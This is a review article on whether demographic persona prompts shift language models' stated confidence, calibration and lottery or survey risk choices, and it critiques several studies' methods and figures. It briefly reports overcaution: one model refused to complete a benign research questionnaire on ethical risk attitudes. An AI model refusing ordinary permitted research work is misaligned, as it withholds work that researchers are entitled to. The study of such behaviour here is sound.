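# Do demographic persona prompts change language models' confidence, risk-taking and calibration?

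## Persona prompts, and how confidence and risk-taking are measured

A persona prompt tells a large language model to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as a woman, a man over 55, or a resident of Dhaka. Suppose a researcher gives a model a ten-question science quiz, asks how many questions it can answer correctly, and then offers it a choice between a sure $8 and an even chance of $20 or nothing. The researcher does this twice, with identical text except that one run opens with "You are a woman" and the other with "You are a man". The researcher can then compare the model's confidence (how many correct answers it predicts), calibration (how closely that prediction matches its actual score), and risk-taking (whether it takes the gamble) between the two runs.

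Researchers measure confidence and risk-taking from what the model writes. The model has no money at stake in the gamble, and a low confidence rating on the quiz need not reflect anything like a feeling of doubt. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to compare the model's answers with.

### Adopted personas and user attributes

The wording of persona prompts varies a good deal. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the template "You are a {race} {gender} in the {age} age group." *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model play a survey respondent with a given age, gender, city, education and monthly income. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives the model a name and pronouns, either Joseph (he/him) or Kelly (she/her). Some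 prompts state a single attribute, but when a prompt combines several, a researcher can attribute a change to gender only by varying gender while keeping the other attributes fixed.

In all of these the model adopts the persona. A user attribute, by contrast, is a fact about the person the model is advising or judging. "You are a woman. Do you take the gamble?" assigns a persona, while "I am a woman. Should I take the gamble?" describes the person asking and leaves the model in its usual role of assistant. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls the two lines of research role-playing and personalization, but many papers use "persona" for both. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses it for user attributes, which it conveys in six ways, including a direct statement, a typical name and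 a history of earlier conversation. In its opening illustration, a model answers a health question with "yes" when given no information about the user, and with "no" when the user is identified as either a woman or a man.

The distinction matters because the same shift in answers should be judged differently in the two situations. If a researcher asks a model to answer as a 60-year-old and then as a 20-year-old, different answers may be what the researcher wanted. But if a 60-year-old and a 20-year-old ask a medical question whose correct answer doesn't depend on age, different advice means something has gone wrong. A finding about one situation is therefore weak evidence about the other.

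The most ambitious use of personas is to simulate survey respondents, at a scale and price that no human panel can match. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes collections of hundreds of thousands to millions of synthetic people, with ages, countries, careers and hobbies, which developers now use to train and evaluate models as well as to imitate the public. Song and colleagues gave two models the demographic details of real respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, then compared the models' lottery choices with the respondents' own. A more everyday use is role-play, such as having a model act as an elementary-school tutor (*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, 2025). Researchers also use personas to test for bias, since changing only one word can reveal what a model associates with a group.

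Measuring a persona effect requires a carefully chosen baseline, because models also respond to small changes of wording that have nothing to do with identity. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested 162 personas against two baselines, one with no persona and one made of 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". If "a woman" changes the answers no more than a reworded "helpful assistant" does, the result is not evidence of a gender effect. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) made a less careful comparison. Answers with and without a persona differed in most statistical tests, but the answers without a persona came from 1,000 news headlines and those with one from 300, and the persona prompts also left out an instruction about emotion. The paper rightly calls the comparison approximate.

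Some persona prompts combine a demographic label with an instruction about how to behave. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had a model gamble as a person who was rich, poor or in between. The rich persona had $10,000 and was told to preserve wealth, while the poor one had $50 and was told to take calculated risks. If the poor persona gambles more, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from being poor and how much from following the instruction. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) makes the same distinction for personas that specify an appetite for risk. Such a prompt changed models' play in a simulated race by 50 percentage points or more, while people's measured risk preferences had almost no direct relation to how they played. A risk persona is an instruction about what to choose, whereas a demographic persona leaves the model to connect the group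 with the choice, and research on gender, age and country studies that connection.

### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the probability or score a model states for its answer being right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models to rate their confidence in each answer with a number between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues put ten questions into one prompt and asked how many the model could answer correctly, so a reply of 8 counts as 80%. They collected the answers in a separate prompt, because models that answer and rate themselves in the same prompt tend to report 80% to 100% regardless of the question.

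That procedural choice can greatly change a model's stated confidence. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 87% when it answered and rated itself together, and 25% when Xu and colleagues separated the two tasks. Its accuracy was similar (31% and 36%). Before comparing persona effects across papers, it helps to check how each paper asked for confidence.

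The scale also affects how to interpret small differences. Michael and colleagues found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in about nine answers out of ten on one of their tests, and a count out of ten can only change in steps of ten percentage points. A difference of two points between personas therefore probably means that the model gave a different round number on a few prompts and the same one on the rest, rather than slightly lower confidence on every question.

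Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, drops the sign, and averages over the bins in proportion to their size:

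ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over all bins. An ECE of zero means that mean confidence equals accuracy in every bin. ECE ignores the sign of each difference, so it doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. Researchers measure that with the confidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy over the whole test. The gap is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident.

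Suppose a model answers 100 questions under each of two personas and gets 70 right both times. Its mean stated confidence is 80% under persona A and 66% under persona B, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are +10 and −4 points. Since accuracy is the same, the 14-point difference comes entirely from stated confidence.

It is tempting to add that persona B is better calibrated, its gap being closer to zero. That does not follow. Suppose the answers fall into bins like this:

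| Persona | Answers in bin | Mean stated confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 95% | 75% | +20 |
| A | 50 | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| B | 50 | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| B | 50 | 42% | 60% | −18 |

The ECE is 10 points for persona A and 14 for persona B. Under B, the model is overconfident in half of its answers and underconfident in the other half, and these errors largely cancel in the gap. The ECE can never be smaller than the size of the gap, but it can be much larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of the ECE, which is that it depends on where the researcher draws the bin boundaries.

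A persona that lowers a model's confidence can improve its calibration. If a model with no persona states confidence ten points above its accuracy, a persona that lowers its stated confidence by ten points without changing its accuracy closes the gap. That change could be described as both a stereotype and an improvement.

### Overestimation, overplacement and the hard-easy effect

Much of the psychological literature used "overconfidence" for several different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five of ten questions right but got three. Overplacement is exaggerating how well you did relative to others, as when a student believes hers was the best score in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is excessive certainty about a belief.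 When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain some figure, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

Overestimation compares a belief about oneself with the facts. Overplacement compares a belief about oneself with a belief about somebody else, and then corrects for any real difference between the two people:

Overplacement = (own expected score − other's expected score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

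Moore and Healy found that the two errors moved in opposite directions as quizzes got harder. They gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, some easy, some hard and some in between, and paid them partly for accurate guesses about their own scores and those of another participant. On easy quizzes people averaged 8.86 correct answers and afterwards estimated 8.64, a slight underestimate, yet they rated themselves too highly relative to others. On hard quizzes they averaged 0.71 and overestimated their score at 1.50, but rated themselves too low relative to others.

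Moore and Healy explain the pattern through imperfect information, without assuming vanity. Suppose people expect to score 5 on a quiz. Afterwards they have only a rough sense of how they did, so they guess a score somewhere between 5 and the truth. They know even less about other people, so their guess for others stays closer to 5. If everyone actually scores 9, a participant might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others. She has underestimated her score by one point and overplaced herself by one point, since (8 − 7) − (9 − 9) = 1. If everyone scores 1, she might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others, overestimating her score by one point and underplacing herself by one point.

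People are too sure of their answers on hard tests and not sure enough on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Language models show it too. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found that the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They also built a test with adjustable difficulty, in which the model guesses a person's age at death from sex and current age, and states how likely the guess is to be within a given number of years of the actual age. For a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The five with a reasoning mode stated probabilities much closer to the true ones than the rest did.

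The effect matters for persona research mainly because it can make results misleading. A model with no persona can be overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one, so finding that a model is underconfident with a female persona means little unless it also answered the same questions with a male persona and with no persona.

Xu and colleagues measure overplacement with the opposite sign from Moore and Healy. They let a persona, such as an expert or a layman, stand in for the other person, and subtract the model's own confidence gap from the persona's. A positive score therefore means that the model rates the persona more generously than itself, relative to accuracy, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement. Michael and colleagues point out that the common question "how sure are you that this answer is correct?" mixes overestimation with overprecision, because being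 too certain of one answer is the same as overrating one's chance of having it right. A predicted score out of ten, which Xu and colleagues collect, comes closer to measuring overestimation alone.

### Choices between lotteries

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure payment over a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. The standard laboratory measure comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). A participant makes ten choices between two lotteries, a safer one that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The payoffs stay fixed, while the chance of the higher payoff, which is the same for both lotteries, rises from one in ten in the first choice to certainty in the tenth.

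| Choice | Chance of higher payoff | Average payoff, safer lottery | Average payoff, riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.475 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.225 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.975 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.725 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.475 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

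A risk-neutral chooser cares only about the average payoff (expected value). At the fourth choice, the safer lottery is worth 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76, and the riskier one is worth 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60. At the fifth, they are worth $1.80 and $1.975, so a risk-neutral chooser takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. Someone who switches later gives up average payoff for safety, and the number of safe choices measures risk aversion. The tenth choice also checks comprehension, since it offers a certain $2.00 against a certain $3.85.

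To turn a count of safe choices into a parameter, economists usually assume constant relative risk aversion. Under this assumption the utility of a sum of money x, meaning how much it is worth to the chooser, is

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

with the natural logarithm taking its place when r = 1. At r = 0 utility equals money and the chooser is risk-neutral. A positive r means risk aversion and a negative r a taste for risk. With r = 0.5, for instance, utility is proportional to the square root of the payoff. At the sixth choice the average square root is about 1.35 for the safer lottery and 1.30 for the riskier, and at the seventh it is 1.37 against 1.47, so this chooser makes six safe choices. Working backwards, six safe choices imply an r between 0.41 and 0.68, and four imply an r between −0.15 and 0.15.

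With these small payoffs, Holt and Laury's participants made 5.2 safe choices on average, and about two thirds made more than four. When the payoffs were twenty times larger, the average was 6.0 if they were paid in cash and 4.9 if they were imaginary. At ninety times the original amounts, the averages were 7.2 for real money and 5.3 for imaginary money. People apparently do not foresee how cautious they will become when a large sum is real. A language model's lotteries are always imaginary, so the fairest human comparison is with people who also had nothing at stake. Comparing the model with people playing for a real $300 could make ordinary choices look reckless.

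Counts of safe choices also can't be compared directly across versions of the task. The Nanjing survey that Song and colleagues used has Holt and Laury's original payoffs, under which four safe choices indicate risk neutrality. The Dhaka survey pays 8 or 6 for the safer option and 20 or 1 for the riskier one, so a risk-neutral respondent would switch to the riskier option at the third choice, and four safe choices indicate caution. This is one reason to compare estimates of r instead of raw counts.

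### Losses, surveys and bargaining

Nobody can lose money in the Holt–Laury task, so it cannot reveal loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of equal size. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, has a separate parameter for it. In the version that Corazzini and colleagues use, the value of an outcome x relative to the starting point is

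v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β set how quickly the effect of each extra dollar shrinks, and λ is the coefficient of loss aversion. At λ = 1, losses and gains weigh the same. Corazzini and colleagues give a human benchmark of about 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for both exponents. Ignoring the exponents, a person with a λ of 2.25 accepts an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain exceeds $225. The full theory also has parameters for how people distort probabilities, so any estimate of λ depends somewhat on how well the rest of the model fits.

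Risk surveys ask people how willing they are to take risks, or how likely they are to do particular risky things, instead of giving them gambles. The widely used DOSPERT questionnaire has 30 such items on a seven-point scale. Some persona studies use the ultimatum game alongside gambling tasks. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The game measures attitudes to fairness more than to risk.

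These instruments do not all measure the same thing. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models and 547 people on surveys, lotteries and real dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to abandon a career and pay to train for a new one. Models with riskier survey answers also gave riskier advice on the dilemmas, but their lottery choices did not predict the advice. The study tested models in their default state, with no demographic persona, and its lottery prompts asked the model for advice to a user. Its results are still a reason for caution about the most common design in this field, which uses lotteries to measure a persona's effect. A persona that leaves a model's lottery choices unchanged may still change its answers to more ordinary questions about risk, and a shift in lottery choices may not appear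 anywhere else.

### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about how demographic labels affect these measures and how they should. Xu and colleagues provide much of the evidence on confidence that personas import stereotypes. They found that some models state lower confidence under a female persona while accuracy barely changes. Others hold that a model standing in for a person should adopt that person's attitude to risk, so a shift may be a success. Weeber and colleagues make a related point about user attributes, that a changed response is desirable as personalization and undesirable as bias. Corazzini and colleagues give reason to think that labels do little by themselves, since their loss-aversion estimates for Joseph and Kelly are identical. Part of the disagreement is about responsiveness, which is how far a model's answers change when the persona changes. If labels do little,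 responsiveness should be low against a fair baseline. If it is high, the next question is human fidelity, or how closely a simulated group's answers match those of the real group. Movement towards the answers of real women and men would support letting models adopt the attitudes of the people they represent, while movement towards a caricature would support the charge of stereotyping. Measurement cannot settle the whole dispute, because an accurate copy of a group's average may still misrepresent what an individual member wants.

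## The view that personas bring group stereotypes into a model's answers

Suppose a model answers the same physics questions equally well when prompted to act as a man or as a woman, but predicts a lower score as the woman. The questions and the model's knowledge of physics are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the word "woman" and whatever the model learned to associate with it in training. According to the stereotype view, a persona prompt that changes confidence in this way has brought a belief about a group into the answers.

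The argument uses accuracy as a control. The confidence gaps of the two personas differ by

gap(woman) − gap(man) = [confidence(woman) − confidence(man)] − [accuracy(woman) − accuracy(man)]

When accuracy is the same under both personas, the second bracket is zero and the whole difference comes from stated confidence. In a study of human participants, the men and women might have studied different things. Here one model answers for both, so that problem mostly disappears, provided that accuracy does stay the same.

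A persona's confidence ratings can be wrong even if they imitate people accurately. Men sometimes report more confidence than women without being more accurate, as they did in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), and the model may simply be copying that gap. But a confidence rating is supposed to show how likely the model's own answers are to be right. If a female tutor persona reports 65%, a male one reports 75%, and both are right 70% of the time, neither rating is correct, and a student who trusts the male tutor more is making a mistake. The view that personas bring in stereotypes is harder to defend for risk-taking, since there is no correct answer to whether someone would go skydiving.

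Research on open-ended text gives some independent reason to expect stereotypes. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models wrote self-descriptions as members of different groups. The descriptions were markedly less varied for non-binary personas and among the most varied for male personas. Models also switched from English to another language in up to 10.5% of texts for Hispanic personas, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. These results don't establish that stereotypes also affect answers given as a number between 0 and 10.

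### The answer-free method

The main evidence on confidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested Meta's Llama-3-70B, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They used nine question sets, one for each subject at each of three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a 57-subject benchmark, and the hardest questions came from GPQA, which was written by people with a PhD or working towards one. The researchers set the randomness of the models' output to zero.

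Xu and colleagues ask for the predicted score and the answers in separate prompts, a method they call Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. Both prompts contain the same ten questions and tell the model not to explain itself. They suspect that producing an answer leads a model to fall back on a habitual high confidence, but they leave the mechanism to future research.

They compared the method with several alternatives. The model could report its confidence along with each answer, give its best few guesses with a probability for each, answer several times so that the researchers could average the results, or answer ten questions and then estimate its score. These are the average calibration errors (ECE, in percentage points) over the nine sets:

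| How the researchers obtained confidence | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported with each answer | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Best guesses with probabilities | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Averaged over three samples | 34.4 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| Score estimate after ten answers | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| Score estimate without answering | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

These averages are calculated from the nine values that Xu and colleagues list for each model. In their column of averages, the entries for Claude 3 and GPT-4o appear to have been swapped. They repeat the mistake in their text, where they say the method cuts GPT-4o's average error by 58.4% compared with reporting confidence alongside each answer. That figure is the reduction for Claude 3. GPT-4o's average error falls from 23.2 to 13.2, or about 43%.

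The last two rows make the fairest comparison, because both ask for one score out of ten and differ mainly in whether the model has to answer in the same prompt. Leaving out the answers cuts the error by 41% for Llama, 64% for Claude 3 and 26% for GPT-4o. So the method helps all three models, and the mistake in the averages doesn't affect the persona results.

The answer-free method calibrates worse on easy questions, however. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right, but its calibration error was 17.1 points with the answer-free method, compared with 1.4 when it reported confidence with each answer. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most ten points on average, so much of that error must be underconfidence. Claude 3 shows the same pattern on the same questions. The persona test uses the answer-free method throughout, so some of the underconfidence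 that Xu and colleagues find in Llama and Claude 3 under every demographic persona may come from the method.

### Results by gender, age and race

For the demographic test, Xu and colleagues began both prompts with a persona sentence that gives a race, a gender and an age group. They combined four races (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and four age bands (18–24, 25–39, 40–54, and 55 and over) into 48 personas. Each gender appears with every race and age band, so a difference between the averages for women and men cannot come from one group being older. However, the test did not include a persona described only as a woman, or one with no stated attributes.

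They report the confidence gap for each group:

| Attribute | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female lowest | Female lowest | Nearly equal |
| Age | 18–24 and 55+ lower than 25–54 | 18–24 and 55+ lower than 25–54 | Little difference |
| Race | Asian lowest | White and Asian lowest | Small differences |

In the two models with a gender difference, the non-binary persona was at least as confident as the male one. Accuracy varied little between personas, so nearly all of the variation came from stated confidence. The stereotype view predicts this pattern. The gender and age results on their own could easily make that view convincing, since many people assume that women are less sure of themselves in science, and that the young and the old know less than people in mid-career.

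Xu and colleagues suggest that training text associates some roles with doing well and others with doing badly, and that this association changes a model's predicted score without changing its performance. Research on model confidence in general makes it plausible that confidence can change without performance changing. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 open models stated with the probability they assigned internally to their chosen answer. The average correlation was only 0.135. Adding remarks such as criticism or approval to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probabilities.

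A demographic label could work the same way, although Zhang and colleagues did not test one. Their finding also complicates the stereotype view. If a remark unrelated to identity can raise a model's confidence, a persona label might change it for reasons unrelated to what the model associates with the group.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues run the demographic test on four more models. They report larger gaps between confidence and accuracy for Google's Gemma 2 9B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B in every demographic category, and much smaller gaps for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-90B. They describe the larger gaps as greater bias and the smaller ones as reduced demographic bias.

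That interpretation mistakes overconfidence for unequal treatment of groups. A model whose expected score is 30 points too high under female, male and non-binary personas is badly calibrated, but it treats the three alike. Gemma and Mixtral were already very overconfident without a persona. On the GPQA physics questions, Gemma's expected score was 71.7% and its actual score was 34.4%, while Mixtral's were 70.6% and 36.1%. Large gaps would therefore be likely under every persona even if the labels had no effect. To support the stereotype view, the gaps would have to differ between groups. If the gaps under personas are also positive, as the results without a persona suggest, then the paper's broader statement that models tend to be underconfident as any human persona does not hold for Gemma and Mixtral either.

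### A contradiction about race, and no significance tests

Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about race. In the introduction, they write that models are more confident with an Asian persona than with personas of other races. In the results, Llama is most underconfident with an Asian persona, and Claude 3 is more underconfident with White and Asian personas than with the others. The conclusion also lists Asian personas among those that make most of the models underconfident. The detailed results are probably more reliable, and the introduction probably reverses the finding.

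The introduction presents high Asian confidence as a stereotype, while the conclusion presents low Asian confidence as part of the same general finding. This inconsistency matters because a stereotype could be found to explain either result. High confidence would match the stereotype that Asian people are good at science, and low confidence the stereotype that they are modest, so neither result really tests the theory. The theory also doesn't easily explain Claude 3's low confidence as a White persona, which matches no familiar belief about White people and science. Gender is a better test, since the stereotype clearly predicts lower confidence for women.

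Even there, the evidence is weak. Xu and colleagues present the demographic results as a chart and a description, without significance tests or confidence intervals. Much of the evidence is therefore the order of the groups, which can easily arise by chance. If the three genders fell in a random order in each of three models, independently, the female persona would come last in at least two of them about 26% of the time. A large difference between the groups would be much stronger evidence, but the text gives no numbers for the size of the difference.

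A check by Xu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large a persona effect should be to matter. Without any persona, they shuffled the questions and asked GPT-4o for its confidence again. Its average confidence across the nine question sets hardly changed, from 80.1% to 80.0%, but it moved by up to five points on individual sets, rising from 51.1% to 56.1% on GPQA chemistry. Asking five questions at a time instead of ten raised the overall average to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues reasonably consider these changes unimportant, but then a persona effect of the same size would be unimportant too.

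The researchers could have tested this properly with the data they already had. Every persona saw the same questions, so they could have compared the female and male predictions for each group of ten and counted how often one was lower. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* crosses two ages, three races and two genders in a similar way, and it does estimate a separate association for each attribute while adjusting for the others. But it measures simulated emotion, so its results can't replace the missing test of confidence.

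The evidence also comes from only one prompt wording. Weeber and colleagues varied how the model learned about a user's identity. They found significant differences between groups in 11 of 18 combinations of cue and attribute on questions about whether somebody had behaved badly, and in 10 of 18 on medical questions. A researcher who used only one cue might therefore have found a difference or found none. This is only a reason for caution, because the study tested attributes of the user rather than personas given to the model.

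### Whose score is the model predicting?

Xu and colleagues also compare expert, layman and randomly chosen personas. All three main models gave the expert higher confidence and the layman lower confidence, but accuracy stayed about the same. Llama and GPT-4o also gave the randomly chosen person low confidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that expert personas can easily inflate a model's confidence.

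The prompts don't support that conclusion. To measure accuracy, the researchers told the model "You are a {role}" before it answered the questions. To measure confidence, they described a person, A, as an expert or a layman in the subject and asked how many questions "A can answer correctly". They then compared the model's prediction of another person's score with its own accuracy in the role.

A low prediction for the layman is sensible, because most people would do badly on graduate-level physics. Suppose the model predicts that a layman will get three questions out of ten right, then gets four right itself when told to be a layman, because the persona doesn't remove its knowledge of physics. The comparison counts this as underconfidence, although the prediction may be accurate for a real layman. So the expertise test measures the model's expectations of other people, and it reveals little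 about how confident the model is when it adopts a persona.

The wording of the demographic test avoids this flaw, since it addresses the model as "you" in both prompts and asks how many questions "you can answer correctly". But a model that adopts the persona might still estimate that person's score instead of its own. A randomly chosen 60-year-old probably cannot do college chemistry, so a model in that role could reasonably predict a low score and then answer the questions at its full ability. This would explain why Llama and Claude 3 were underconfident as every human persona, including those not stereotyped as bad at science.

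On this reading, the model is generally underconfident because it predicts the persona's score but answers with its own knowledge. The difference between women and men would remain. If the model predicts a lower score for a woman than for a man of the same age and race, that still reflects an assumption about groups and could still be called stereotyping. But the reading weakens the claim that the persona lowers the model's confidence in its own answers. To test this, one could ask the model, in the same role, how many questions the persona would get right and how likely the submitted answers are to be correct. If only the first estimate falls for women, the persona has changed the model's description of the person but not its assessment of the answers.

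### Role-play with a risk survey

The argument from accuracy does not apply to risk-taking, so researchers looking for stereotypes there have to compare the roles with one another. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a 50-item version of the DOSPERT risk survey, with ten items each on ethical, financial, health, recreational and social risks. The model rates from 1 to 5 how likely it is to do things such as bet a day's income on the horses or argue with a friend. Its score is the total divided by the maximum of 250, so the lowest possible score is 20%, and a model that answers "not sure" to every item scores 60%.

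They first tested twelve models without roles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious (38.4), and the small Llama 3.2-3b was the least cautious (61.2). They gave six of the models the survey five times each to check whether scores were stable, and Claude's stayed between 38 and 40. The table of these runs lists Claude's mean as 70.19, which must be a misprint because its highest score was 40.

Zeng and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play different people. It scored 58.8 as a man and 41.2 as a woman. If both figures are on the scale of the earlier tests, the average rating was about 2.9 for the man, close to "not sure", and 2.1 for the woman, close to "unlikely". The 17.6-point gap is far larger than Claude's variation between runs, and not much smaller than the 22.8-point gap between the most cautious and the most adventurous of the twelve models. The male persona was more willing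 to buy illegal drugs, cheat on exams and shoplift, among other things.

This gender difference is much clearer than any in the confidence results, but it comes from one model, and there is no sign that the researchers repeated the role-play or varied its wording. The two scores also add up to exactly 100. That may be a coincidence, but the scores could also be shares of a combined total, as the paper doesn't state the unit. If they are shares, the man still scores about 1.4 times as high as the woman, but neither score can be compared with the 38.4 that Claude scored without a role.

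Risk-taking also varied with the persona's occupation and ethnicity. Freelance artists were open to social and recreational risks, farmers were cautious except about health, and Han Chinese personas were the most cautious overall. White American personas were more willing than African American ones to take social and recreational risks. Zeng and colleagues call these results stereotypes and say they are "not necessarily accurate".

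For unethical behavior they wrote a longer survey with the help of language models. This Ethical Decision-Making Risk Attitude Scale (EDRAS) has 106 statements, such as falsifying time records to claim overtime pay, rated from 1 to 7. Scores are again percentages of the maximum, and the lowest possible is 14.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to take it, so the role-play results come from other models:

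| Model | No role | Doctor | Teacher | Artist | Politician | Technical secondary school | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 24.9 | 24.1 | 38.8 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.1 | 22.4 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 49.3 | 38.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.2 | 27.4 | 19.1 | 43.5 | 35.7 | 43.5 | 15.4 |
| moonshot-v1 | – | 23.2 | 16.3 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 24.5 |

All four models rated artists and politicians as more willing to behave unethically than doctors and teachers, and people with a technical secondary education as more willing than people with a PhD. GPT-4 Turbo's score for the PhD holder is close to the minimum, which means it rated nearly every misdeed as extremely unlikely. The models come from two companies, so their agreement is less likely to be a coincidence. GPT-4 Turbo scored artists well above politicians, and moonshot-v1 gave the two almost the same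 score, so the results are less uniform than Zeng and colleagues suggest when they write that politicians score highest.

Zeng and colleagues treat these differences as a measure of bias, because they hold that a model playing a role displays the traits it associates with that role. They distinguish harmless associations, such as artists being more likely than farmers to take up dangerous sports, from harmful ones. If a model's answers also imply that artists are more likely to buy illegal drugs, they misrepresent a whole profession, and using such a model to help decide on loans or medical treatment might lead to unfair treatment.

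They have no human answers to compare with. If male respondents scored 17.6 points higher than female ones on the same survey, a perfect simulation would show the same difference, which they would count as bias. The method can detect that a model associates a group with a behavior, but not whether that association is accurate. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) comes closer to testing accuracy. Its personas match the age, sex, education and income of participants in earlier human studies, and they complete DOSPERT and a questionnaire on security habits, so their answers can be compared with human results.

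The comparison with no role is also hard to interpret, because a question like "How likely are you to smoke a pack of cigarettes a day?" makes sense for a model playing a farmer but is rather unclear for a model with no role. Fish and colleagues raise the same doubt about questions on skydiving and affairs. They asked models to answer from their own preferences as if they were in the situation described, and they argue that the answers still reflect something general about the model. Even so, if the score rises when a role is added, part of the rise may come from the model now answering as a person with a body and an income. The comparison between the male and female personas does not have this problem.

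### The age of the models

Both studies tested only models from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind current systems. No one appears to have directly repeated the demographic confidence test on 2026 models. The closest later work is *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), in which models simulated personality traits while judging the relevance of documents. Personas low in conscientiousness or high in neuroticism were less overconfident, and their overconfidence and underconfidence were fairly balanced. Persona prompts can therefore still change stated confidence, but a prompt about neuroticism is much closer to an instruction about how sure to be than a prompt about gender is.

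Xu and colleagues take GPT-4o's nearly equal results as a sign that recent models are making progress, but the release dates give little support to that. Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o came out within eleven weeks of one another in early 2024, so GPT-4o probably differed because of how OpenAI trained it. These results don't establish whether later models from other companies share its even confidence or still have the differences found in Llama and Claude 3.

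## The view that a model should take on the risk attitudes of the person it represents

Zeng and colleagues counted a difference between male and female personas as bias. Other researchers think a good assistant should produce differences of this kind, because they want it to make decisions on a person's behalf. Someone who lets an assistant invest her savings or negotiate a settlement wants it to choose as she would. There is no correct answer to whether she should take $40,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $100,000. The gamble is worth $10,000 more on average, but if she needs $40,000 to keep her house, she has good reason to refuse it, and an assistant acting for her should refuse it too.

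Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* asks what attitudes toward risk should guide the decisions of AI agents, which act on people's behalf as well as answering their questions, given that people's own attitudes vary widely and can be very strong. Any single built-in attitude would be wrong for many users. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* that "more responsiveness of AI makes it a more representative assistant". They add that a model whose risk attitude cannot be changed may be an inadequate assistant. On this view, a model that makes the same choices under every persona has a defect.

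The argument also applies to simulated groups. If retirees choose more cautiously than students, a model that answers identically for both misrepresents at least one of them. A model that gives every simulated retiree the average retiree's answer is also a poor substitute for a survey, since real retirees disagree with one another. An assistant acting for one retiree needs information about what that retiree wants, and the average may provide none.

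The argument for letting a persona change a model's behavior applies mostly to risk-taking, because the model's stated confidence still has to match its accuracy, whatever persona it is given.

### Lottery choices as a man and as a woman

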